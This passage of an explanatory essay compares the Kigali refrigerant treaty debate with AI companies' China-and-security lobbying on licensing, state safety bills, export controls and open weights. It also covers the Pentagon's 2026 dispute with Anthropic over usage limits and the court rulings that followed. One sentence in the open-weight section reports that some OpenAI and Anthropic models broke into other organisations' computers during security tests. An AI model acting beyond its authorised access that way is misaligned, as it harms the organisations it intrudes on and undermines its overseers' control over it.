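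AHRI's figures were very different. Yurek told the Senate that HFO refrigerants cost only 2 to 7% more than HFCs. He cited *Consumer Cost Impacts of U.S. Ratification of the Kigali Amendment* (2018), a second study by Inforum and JMS Consulting for the same sponsors. The two sides were probably comparing different things. Lieberman chose one pure HFO at retail prices, while many HFO products are blends that still contain a lot of HFC. Yurek also pointed out that refrigerant makes up less than 1% of the cost of a home air-conditioning system. Even an eightfold increase in its price would add at most 7% to the total. The increase would matter much more to a driver whose old air conditioner leaks, and Lieberman worried most about repairs to existing equipment.

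Yurek had a good example from the previous transition. In the early 1990s, forecasters expected HFC-134a to cost $4 to $12 a pound in the long run, or $7 to $20 after inflation, but by 2022 it sold in bulk for about $3. Yurek took the forecast from a 1994 paper by Lieberman. However, a product's price thirty years after launch is weak evidence of what customers pay while its patents last.

Letting buyers decide would have protected them from higher prices, but buyers do not pay for the warming their refrigerants cause. CFC substitutes had faced the same problem. The CEI was right that the patent holders needed a law to create their market, but that does not mean the law was bad.

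### The Senate vote

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the Kigali Amendment in May 2022 without opposition. By September some Republicans were objecting that China was getting easier terms, according to ABC 17 News' *Senate approves treaty to combat climate crisis*. The Montreal Protocol still classed China as a developing country, which gave it about ten more years to comply and access to the treaty's Multilateral Fund. The United States was the fund's largest contributor.

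In the floor debate, published in the Congressional Record as *Amendment to Montreal Protocol ("Kigali Amendment")* (2022), Mike Lee, a Republican from Utah, said the Senate was about to ratify a treaty that "treats China with kid gloves" and uses American taxpayers' money to subsidise Chinese companies. Among the treaty's supporters, Carper wanted the world's air conditioners to be stamped "Made in America," not "Made in China." Robert Menendez, the Democrat who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, said that China had "doubled down on yesterday's chemicals" while the United States led on the alternatives, and that joining was "good for the United States and our businesses, and it is bad for China."

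Lee and Dan Sullivan, a Republican from Alaska, proposed an amendment to the Senate's resolution of consent. It declared that China "is not a developing country" and required the Secretary of State to propose, before the treaty's 35th meeting of parties, removing China from the list of developing countries. The other parties could still reject the proposal. Menendez called the complaint fair and voted for the amendment, but noted that China would keep its status whether or not the United States joined.

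On 21 September 2022 the Senate adopted Lee and Sullivan's amendment by 96 votes to 0, then consented to ratification of the Kigali Amendment by 69 to 27. The full text and both roll calls are from *Treaty Document No. 117-1* (Capito 2022), a statement by the senior Republican on the Senate's environment committee. Twenty-one Republicans voted for ratification. Lee and Sullivan voted against it, even though the Senate had adopted their condition. In 1988 the Senate had approved the original Montreal Protocol by 83 to 0.

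The condition may not have decided the result. The Senate had voted 64 to 30 to end debate the previous day, according to the Congressional Record. Three Republicans who voted against ending debate, including their leader, Mitch McConnell, voted for the treaty after the China condition passed. Without them it would have had 66 of 96 votes, two more than it needed. Other Republicans may have supported the treaty all along because they expected the condition, but there is no way to tell from the roll calls.

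Capito supported ratification because the AIM Act already required the cuts and the treaty gave the EPA no new powers. The AIM Act also weakened the economic case for ratification, because the 2018 study had compared ratification with a United States that had no HFC policy. Yurek attributed only about 17,000 of the 33,000 jobs to ratification, but President Biden credited the vote with all 33,000 in a statement quoted by S&P Global (2022). Six days after the vote, a senator called the estimate a "University of Maryland study" (Congressional Record (2022)), which correctly described Inforum but omitted Steed's firm.

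### Why China could count in favour of limits

Both sides argued from the fact that China was the largest exporter. In 2016 it exported $668 million of fluorocarbons, the group that includes HFCs and HFOs, while the United States exported $298 million. If American companies had had no substitute to sell, limits with a ten-year delay for China would have seemed to favor Chinese producers, as Lee believed they did. But American companies owned the leading substitute, so supporters could present a limit as a way to take customers from China.

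The argument depended on how quickly foreign customers switched from HFCs. The fastest-growing markets for cooling are in developing countries, which have until the 2040s to finish cutting HFCs and can buy cheap Chinese supplies in the meantime. Yurek answered that American ratification would draw these markets into the treaty. But more than 110 countries had ratified by the spring of 2021, before the United States did.

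His stronger argument was based on the treaty's trade rules, which bar members from trading HFCs with countries outside the Kigali Amendment after 2032. The United States had helped design similar rules in 1987 to discourage other countries from staying out, and American exporters now cited the Kigali rules as a reason for the United States to join. This argument did not depend on China making refrigerants.

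Supporters did use the language of security. Carper spoke of "economic and national security interests" and Menendez of "greater security at home", but neither named a military use for a refrigerant. If American companies had lost the HFO market to China, they would have lost sales and jobs. AI companies that cite China are usually discussing a technology that armies also want, so the possible loss is harder to measure and easier to present as intolerable. The HFC limits also cost most buyers little, and people could still cool their homes.

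### Chemours and the coolants without patents

Chemours also used the argument about American leadership against products that were better for the climate than its own. In May 2017 its chief executive, Mark Vergnano, met Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA. The Sierra Club later obtained the company's letter requesting the meeting. Chemours wanted quick approval of its HFO products and asked the agency to "help protect U.S. leadership" in refrigerants and the company's own large investments.

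Chemours was worried about competition from "natural" refrigerants such as propane, isobutane, ammonia and carbon dioxide, which are unpatented and cheaper than HFOs. It conceded that they might be preferable for some uses, but wrote that they had "poor energy performance, higher operating costs, and severe safety risks." The Intercept called this largely incorrect. Some systems that use natural refrigerants do cost more, but many cost less. Propane is flammable, but Chemours's HFOs can also burn, which weakens the company's safety objection.

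The difference for the climate could be large. Natural refrigerants warm the climate at most four times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Pure HFO-1234yf has a similarly small effect, but Chemours also sold blends of HFOs and HFCs as having low warming potential. One of these blends warms the climate 573 times as much as carbon dioxide, and another, which the National Hockey League was using in its ice rinks, 1,282 times as much. Some HFOs also break down into trifluoroacetic acid, a persistent chemical that is accumulating in water and is very hard to remove.

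Chemours did not get everything it wanted, because in August 2018 the EPA allowed wider use of isobutane and propane as refrigerants in household refrigerators. European manufacturers had been selling refrigerators that used them since the 1990s.

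## China and national security in AI companies' lobbying since 2023

Since 2023, American AI companies have told their government that the United States must stay ahead in AI, and increasingly that it must stay ahead of China. They have made this argument while seeking very different policies. OpenAI combined a mild version of it with a request for licensing in 2023, then used it against a state safety bill in 2024 and in favour of a voluntary federal scheme in 2025. Anthropic has used it to ask for tighter limits on chip sales, and Nvidia has used it to oppose such limits.

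### OpenAI's reversal on licensing

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that "regulatory intervention by governments will be critical" and suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain level of capability (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he also proposed that outsiders test models before release and that companies publish the results.

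He made his security claim in the same statement, saying that powerful AI had to be developed with democratic values in mind and that "this means that US leadership is critical." He did not mention China in his opening remarks, and he treated leadership and licensing as compatible. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, was warier of regulation and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

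In Europe, OpenAI was already resisting some binding rules. A comparison of the companies' lobbying records by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, found that OpenAI pressed EU officials in 2023 to weaken parts of the AI Act. OpenAI argued that models like GPT-4 should not face strict duties unless someone adapted them for specific uses. Altman's testimony alone therefore overstates how much regulation the company would accept, though he could consistently have wanted licences for more powerful future models and lighter rules for the one he was selling.

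On 8 May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. He had proposed such a requirement two years earlier.

In the meantime, President Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI and made American "dominance" in the technology official policy in January 2025. That same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. OpenAI also had a much larger business to protect. Any of these changes could explain the reversal, but the public record does not show which did.

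### SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have applied to developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. They would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued them.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, wrote to Wiener on 2 August 2024 to oppose the bill. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up to the most advanced American AI models" and that this made it "the worst time" to add new burdens. The firm cited one New York Times article for the first claim.

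The letter also warned that California might lose developers to other states and countries, "including China." Its examples were Apple, HP and Tesla, which had moved their headquarters or built large new sites in places like Texas and North Carolina. These moves are some evidence that California's rules send companies to Texas, but not that a company would move to China, where it would be subject to a government the letter itself described as a security threat.

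On 21 August, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill (OpenAI 2024). Its two security arguments were that federal agencies understand the chemical, biological and nuclear risks covered by the bill better than a state board could, and that clear federal rules "would help the U.S. maintain its competitive advantage against countries like China."

The argument about expertise is the stronger of the two, since much of what governments know about such weapons is secret. But no federal law existed to take the bill's place. Kwon cited voluntary commitments, a presidential order and international declarations, and named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. These would have given legal backing to the government's AI Safety Institute, expanded access to research computing and paid for education, but none would have required developers to do anything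 before releasing a model.

Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is nearly right, since Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing the safety plans but not to the plans themselves. Wiener's office also pointed to two national-security experts who backed the bill, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*. They were Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Defense Department's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense. Both names appear in Longterm Wiki's summary of Wiener's press release.

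Google and Meta opposed the bill too. Anthropic asked for changes, which softened the bill, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs." Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported it. Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The main reason he gave was that it singled out the most expensive models regardless of their use, so the veto is weak evidence that the argument about China worked.

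### The March 2025 submissions

In February 2025 the White House asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan and received 8,755 comments, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). The request followed from Trump's order on dominance, which gave respondents a reason to use the same language. OpenAI put a line from the order at the top of its submission, and Anthropic's first sentence offered support for maintaining "America's dominance and leadership". The companies' requests are therefore better evidence of their own priorities than their wording is.

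OpenAI (2025) made the most requests justified by competition with China. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote that America's lead over China "is not wide and is narrowing." He presented DeepSeek's R1 as a sign of how close the race was, although he thought R1 was at best equal to several American models.

OpenAI's first request was for preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. State legislators had proposed 781 AI bills that year. Lehane argued that China would gain from such laws because they "are easier to enforce with domestic AI companies" than with companies based in China. American CFC makers had made much the same argument about the 1978 spray-can ban. OpenAI proposed replacing state laws with a "purely voluntary" partnership with the Commerce Department. Companies that joined would let the government test their models. They would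 get help winning government contracts and protection from state laws on the safety of frontier models, for which OpenAI gave SB 1047 as an example.

OpenAI went further in its request about copyright. It trains its models on large amounts of text that other people own, and The New York Times was suing it over this. The company's defence is fair use, an American legal doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Lehane called applying fair use to AI "a matter of national security" and argued that Chinese developers would have "unfettered access" to the same material. He wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if American companies did not have that access too.

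OpenAI's argument treats free use and no use as the only possibilities. A company that loses in court can still buy licences, as the News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,000 media organisations, proposed in its submission. Licences would cost money and take time to negotiate, as Google complained, but OpenAI did not try to show that the cost would decide a race between countries. The legal argument has support outside the industry. In *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* (2025), Sag, a law professor at Emory University, also told the White House that fair use was necessary to American leadership in AI and that the government should be ready to act if the courts decided otherwise.

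OpenAI used the same reasoning to ask for a national-security waiver from environmental reviews of new power plants, and for government money to build custom models for intelligence and nuclear work. In October 2025, it told the White House that "electricity is a strategic asset" on which the country's AI advantage and security depend (OpenAI, 2025).

*American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) compared the other large companies' proposals and showed that they wanted different things. They disagreed about state laws and about a rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025 to stop advanced chips from reaching China through other countries. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy freely, most countries could buy up to a cap, and China and a few others could not buy any.

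| Company | State AI laws | Chip exports |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Override them; set up a voluntary federal scheme | Keep the controls on China; let more countries buy without a cap |
| Google | Override them with one national framework | Ease the rule, which burdened American cloud companies |
| Microsoft | No published proposal at the time | Let more countries buy without a cap; spend more on enforcement |
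| Anthropic | Came out against overriding them later that year | Control weaker chips too; tighten the limits on the middle tier |

Each company's requests suited its business. According to heise online's *OpenAI declares AI a "national security issue" and calls for US dominance*, OpenAI, which specialises in AI, hoped to benefit from national regulation, while Google, which sells worldwide, wanted open international markets. Anthropic buys chips but doesn't sell them, so the controls it asked for would have done its business little harm while hindering its Chinese competitors.

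### Preemption in Congress and the White House

OpenAI admitted in a footnote to its submission that only Congress could override state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI, Google and Meta as supporters of preemption that year and Anthropic as an opponent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in The New York Times in June that states should keep the power to set standards for safety and transparency.

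On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Many Republican governors had opposed the moratorium, as had campaigners for children's online safety. Almost every senator who voted to remove it also regarded China as a serious rival, so the argument about China could fail against a concern that voters already had, such as what chatbots tell children.

California then passed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Anthropic supported the bill, OpenAI opposed it, and Meta called it a step in the right direction after the legislature had passed it. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they would prefer a single federal standard, but OpenAI wanted states to stop regulating AI until there was one, while Anthropic wanted them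 to continue.

Anthropic supported some state laws, but Jack Clark, who leads its policy work, criticised a similar bill, New York's RAISE Act. Trade groups that represent Google and Meta urged the governor to veto it.

In December 2025 Trump used an executive order to do part of what the Senate had refused to do by law. He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered burdensome. He justified the order by saying the United States was in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. A president cannot cancel a state law, so SB 53 remained in force, but a state that passed a new AI law could now expect a lawsuit.

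### Advertising and political money

Some of the bluntest uses of the argument came from groups the companies funded. Meta spent more than $85 million on the American Edge Project, which called AI regulation "pro-China legislation" in advertisements, according to *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, a critical 2024 article in Responsible Statecraft.

Marc Andreessen, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, has said that in private meetings in Washington, policymakers start out in favour of regulating AI but move to "we need to beat the Chinese" once he brings up China. He has an interest in seeming persuasive, but Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who reports on the industry, drew a similar conclusion from the industry's behaviour. Hashim told Responsible Statecraft that experienced lobbyists talk about China so much "because it works."

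In August and September 2025 the industry's supporters announced three super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The largest, Leading the Future, started with more than $100 million, including money from Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into the other two. Leading the Future promised to oppose policies that would slow innovation or help China gain superiority in AI, presenting the two kinds of policy as much the same.

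### The argument and the evidence for it

The companies rarely set the argument out in full. Put together from their letters and submissions, it has three premises:

1. A lead in AI matters to a country's military strength and security.
2. Regulation at home costs lead time.
3. China will not accept similar limits.

It follows that regulation at home makes the country less secure.

The best evidence for the first premise comes from Anthropic, which used it to ask for more government oversight. Anthropic (2025) reported that its newest model had become better at supporting parts of biological-weapons development, a finding from its own tests that voluntary exercises with the American and British AI safety institutes confirmed. It also found that DeepSeek's R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the person asking was plainly malicious, although Anthropic did not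 think R1 was yet capable enough to be a security threat. These results support the claim that advanced models matter to security, but they do not show that a lead of a few months over China does, because a dangerous model is a threat whichever country is ahead.

OpenAI argued for the first premise differently. It warned that DeepSeek had to give the Chinese government users' data on demand, that Beijing could make the company manipulate its models, and that China would press poorer countries to adopt Chinese systems. These are reasonable concerns about espionage and influence, but they don't establish a military advantage. OpenAI mostly took that advantage for granted, although it proposed models for intelligence analysis and nuclear work. Armies' current purchases from AI companies are better evidence on whether AI gives a military advantage than anything in the companies' lobbying.

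On the second premise, the companies described burdens but did not measure delay. OpenAI cited 781 proposed bills, but most state bills never become law, and many of these had nothing to do with training frontier models. Andreessen Horowitz was more specific about SB 1047, objecting that executives would have to certify risks under penalty of perjury, that start-ups would need expensive lawyers, and that a first violation could cost a company 10% of what it had spent on computing power. These burdens are real but mostly legal, and Wiener removed the perjury clause before the final vote.

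OpenAI wrote in its 2025 submission that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so every tenfold increase in resources adds one equal step. If a safety law used up 5% of a developer's budget, an invented figure, the developer would lose about 2% of one step, because the logarithm of 0.95 is about −0.02. By this rule, a law that only costs money would have to be extremely expensive to erase the lead. A law that delayed training for several months could do more damage, because a company cannot easily make up lost time. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 required developers to wait for government approval.

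The third premise has the least support. Lehane wrote, without citing a source, that there was "little doubt" that Chinese developers would have free access to data. China probably enforces foreign copyright weakly, but the premise must also hold for safety rules. China had signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, a statement about the risks of advanced AI that Kwon praised in his letter. The declaration was not binding, so China's signature shows only that it might accept limits.

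DuPont had also started from the premise that foreign competitors would not follow an American rule, and by 1986 it had concluded that governments should negotiate a rule for everyone. Altman came close to this position in 2023, when he asked Congress to examine "opportunities for global coordination." In March 2025 OpenAI wanted a different kind of coordination, in which the United States would work with its allies to ban Chinese chips.

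Even if all three premises are true, they show only that a rule has a drawback. Whether that drawback is worth accepting depends on how likely and how bad the harm the rule is meant to prevent would be. The premises also count equally against federal and state rules. To prefer federal rules, a company needs the further argument that fifty sets of rules are harder to follow than one. That is a fair point about administration, but it does not depend on competition with China.

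### Anthropic, Nvidia and the chip controls

In March 2025, Anthropic mainly asked for stricter export controls, which are government limits on selling listed goods abroad. Axios (2025) reported that before Anthropic sent its submission, Amodei and Clark arranged to meet members of several congressional committees, including the House committee on China, to press for these controls.

Nvidia's H20 was the chip Anthropic most wanted to control. Nvidia had designed it for the Chinese market to stay within existing American export limits, and Anthropic called its exemption a loophole. The H20 is worse than Nvidia's H100 at the first stage of training a model, but very good at generating text. Developers increasingly improve a model by having it produce huge numbers of answers and rewarding the good ones, so a chip that generates text quickly is useful for training too.

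Anthropic also wanted a lower limit on orders exempt from review. Buyers in the middle tier of countries could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without review, and Anthropic feared that smugglers would use such orders to supply China. It asked for more money for the office that enforces the controls. It also wanted the government to help developers guard their models, because a thief who copied a finished model would benefit from all the chips used to train it.

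Nvidia, which had billions of dollars of Chinese sales at stake, also invoked American leadership in AI. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued repeatedly in 2025 that Chinese developers would buy from Huawei if they could not buy American chips, and that the United States leads in AI only as long as the world builds on American technology. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made a similar case to the White House in March, saying that the export controls hurt American companies "without meaningfully slowing China's progress."

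Anthropic said the controls had "effectively constrained" rival states. The two companies disagreed about whether a shortage of American chips slows Chinese developers more than it helps Chinese chipmakers. Neither could settle the question in 2025, because the controls were only a few years old and no one can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them.

The government restricted the H20 in April 2025 and agreed to allow sales again in July. It also published the AI Action Plan that month, and Anthropic responded in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that strict export controls and transparency standards were still "crucial next steps for securing American AI leadership." Anthropic was using national security to argue for a limit on another company's product. ICI had done something similar in the 1990s, when it supported an early end to HCFCs in which DuPont had invested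 more heavily.

### The open-weight dispute of 2026

In July 2026 the companies split again, over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, had matched the best American systems. In the same weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, the heads of the largest companies published competing plans within two weeks of each other.

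Huang argued that open models give American developers and cyber defenders more tools. Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed his open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Three days later Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation, but not for a ban on open models. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, which lets a follower catch up cheaply. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that spreading powerful AI widely was itself a protection, because it would stop a few companies and governments from controlling it.

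Nvidia's Jensen Huang took the Chinese model Kimi K3 as a sign that the United States needed more open models of its own, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei took it as a sign that China was getting too much help from American chips and models. Each position suited the company's business. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open model, while Anthropic sells access to closed models and loses customers when a free one is nearly as good.

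Some positions were harder to explain by commercial interest. OpenAI signed Huang's letter although it sells closed models. Google also signed, ten days after Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, proposed an industry-funded body under federal oversight to test models before release. Its reviews would be voluntary but might later become binding. More than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories signed a petition for tools to slow AI development, which Altman told reporters OpenAI's researchers had helped shape.

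By then the government had begun to use security powers on the developers themselves. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that let officials review powerful new models for up to 30 days before release. Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to make Anthropic take two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide. Anthropic had itself recommended export restrictions on certain models in March 2025. A company that persuades officials to treat AI as a strategic asset also gives them a reason to control its own products, possibly in ways it did not ask for.

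Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration in August to object to how it was using these powers. They said that if American models could disappear without warning, businesses would "migrate to models from foreign vendors", including Chinese ones. The senators used the argument about China to ask for clear and predictable rules. Their account of why customers choose Chinese models is doubtful. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that the main reasons were price and the freedom to adapt a downloaded model, although he agreed that the administration's unpredictability made things worse.

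### The critics and their opponents

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in 2023 that the industry was using an AI race with China to fend off regulation in general. Its evidence predates the current debate. A photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, which included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies." In 2021 a trade group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that proposed competition laws would endanger national security. Twelve former defence and intelligence officials followed with a similar letter, and Politico found that all of them had ties to organisations that large technology companies funded. In 2022 the US Chamber of Commerce made a similar argument against a federal privacy bill.

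An industry that cites China against competition law, privacy law, copyright and safety testing may be using whatever argument works. That is a reason for suspicion, but the argument could still be true, since many different rules could create the same real disadvantage. AI Now's second point is stronger because it challenges a premise. The lobbyists described China as having no rules while Beijing was fining Alibaba and Tencent under its competition law and writing its own data protection laws. AI Now did not claim that these laws were adequate or well enforced. They are also little evidence of whether China would restrain its most advanced models.

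Critics on the right have reached a similar view of the companies' motives but drawn the opposite conclusion about policy. In the Washington Examiner's *Big AI subsidizes the Left* (2026), Joe Grogan, a former adviser to Trump, warned Republicans not to let OpenAI and Anthropic "turn patriotic language into a protection racket." He saw their warnings about cheap Chinese models as a request for protection from competition. He considered the Chinese challenge real and argued for meeting it with less regulation and more building.

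The companies' defenders can reply that many people who believe in the rivalry have no AI model to sell. Both the Trump and Biden administrations restricted chip exports to China, although this cost Nvidia, one of the country's most valuable companies, a great deal of money. Just Security compared submissions made to the White House in 2025 and found concern about China's progress in nearly all of them, including those from think tanks and civil-liberties groups. However, some official voices have a stake in the issue. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the national commission that warned in 2021 that China would probably overtake the United States in AI within a decade. Two years later, he founded a company to make attack drones.

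The reply is convincing about the rivalry but adds little to the case against regulation, because people with no commercial stake disagree about what to do. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, cited China as a reason to protect open models but also asked for outside oversight of the government's use of AI for security. In his 2021 order on competition, President Biden rejected the idea that the country needs dominant domestic companies to counter foreign ones. Shanahan and Weber, who had spent their careers on military threats, supported SB 1047.

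## Military contracts and what they change for an AI company

While AI companies were telling Washington that their technology was vital to national security, they were also starting to sell it to the armed forces. This work has brought them little money so far, but it matters because a government that relies on a product cares about the limits its maker puts on its use. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic give up two limits on military use and barred it from defence contracts when it refused. Anthropic kept the limits, but the Pentagon can buy from its competitors.

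### From bans on military use to Pentagon contracts

Several developers initially had rules against military work. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. Meta had a similar ban in its terms for Llama, its family of open-weight models.

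In November 2024 Meta exempted American defence agencies and their contractors from its ban on military use of its Llama models. The ban had not stopped researchers with ties to the Chinese military from adapting an older Llama model, which anyone could download. In December OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, an American weapons company, on defences against drones. Google deleted its promise about weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika explained the change by saying that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies should work with them to support national security.

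These companies had voluntarily adopted the limits they were now dropping. They had cited foreign rivals to oppose proposed laws, and Meta and Google now cited them to explain why they were relaxing their own rules.

By July 2025 the Pentagon had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes Anthropic's earlier work with the government. Intelligence and defence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, and the Pentagon cleared the company to work on top-secret projects after an 18-month review. Anthropic let military users analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations with Claude, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare,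 in which the AI itself decides to kill.

### What a defence customer is worth

Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, so it could bring in at most $100 million a year. Press reports in mid-2025 put the company's annualized revenue at about $4 billion, so the agreement was worth at most 2.5% of that. CFCs brought in a similar share of DuPont's revenue in 1986, 2.2%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in about $350 billion in 2024, and $100 million a year is about 0.03% of that. None of these companies needed the money, although they may have expected much larger contracts later.

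The indirect business is bigger, because defence contractors build Claude into their own products and services. Anthropic told the court that if the government's measures took full effect, it could lose 50 to 100% of its defence-related revenue and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total 2026 revenue. Even $2 billion would be twenty times the most it could earn in a year from the Pentagon agreement. Anthropic was suing over the loss, so it had a reason to make the estimate large.

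Military suppliers also get access to officials. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the Trump administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), commissioned Project Meridian to advise on how to preserve the country's military advantage. According to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'*, its leaders include Elon Musk, who owns xAI, and Palmer Luckey, who founded Anduril. Three watchdog groups sued in November, arguing that the project broke a law requiring open meetings and balanced membership. A judge ordered the Pentagon to preserve the project's messages but has not yet ruled on that claim. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the project, said participants would gain no advantage in government purchasing. Even so, executives who help decide what the military needs can shape demand for what they sell.

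The government wants an uninterrupted supply of the AI models it uses. When President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude in February 2026, he gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to do so, presumably because they could not replace it at once. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a partisan article that cites CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after its talks with the company had collapsed. A customer that depends on a model has a reason to object when the developer withdraws it or restricts what it will do, and those are two of the main ways a developer can restrain itself.

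### The two limits Anthropic kept

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use the model "for all lawful uses." In January 2026 Hegseth required a similar clause in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

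Dario Amodei gave different reasons for the two bans in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He thought Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he was concerned that AI enables things that existing law "was not written to address." For example, an agency might lawfully buy or collect many small pieces of information about a person and use AI to combine them into a detailed record of their life.

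Both limits were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. It could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude or switch off a model that the military had installed. Hegseth objected to the principle of such limits, telling Amodei on 24 February that the department had many other vendors, and that they "would never hold any veto power" over it. Amodei replied publicly two days later that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the department's terms.

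Michael later made a more serious charge, testifying that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. If so, a commander might have had to wait for a company's answer during an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any control over operations beyond the usage policy. But if the company can waive a ban on request, it has a say in particular cases that it would not have under a flat ban.

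### The government's measures

At the 24 February meeting Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Lin pointed out that the two threats implied Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

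AI companies had spent years telling the government that their products were strategic assets. Hegseth treated that claim as true when he threatened to use the Defense Production Act, since a government can reasonably refuse to let a supplier withhold something the country's defence depends on.

On 27 February, Trump announced on social media that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth posted the same day that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic," even if that activity had nothing to do with defence. If he had been able to enforce this, Anthropic could have lost many of its largest customers and suppliers. A limit on CFCs, by contrast, threatened only DuPont's CFC business, not its other products, such as nylon.

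On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The next day Michael, who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei the latest contract language and told him, "I think we are very close here." So the Pentagon was still trying to buy from a company it had just called an unacceptable threat to national security.

### Two courts and two laws

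Anthropic sued in California over one designation and in Washington, D.C., over the other. Both courts considered the same events, but the laws at issue define a supply chain risk differently. The comparison below uses Lin's order and law firms' accounts of the Washington ruling, including Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

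| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
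| Effect | A permanent injunction blocks the designation | The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its contracts |

Lin also found that Hegseth had no legal power to order a general boycott. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after the military installed it, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin found nothing to suggest that it would. She noted that the Pentagon had called Claude's performance good for two years while the same limits were in force.

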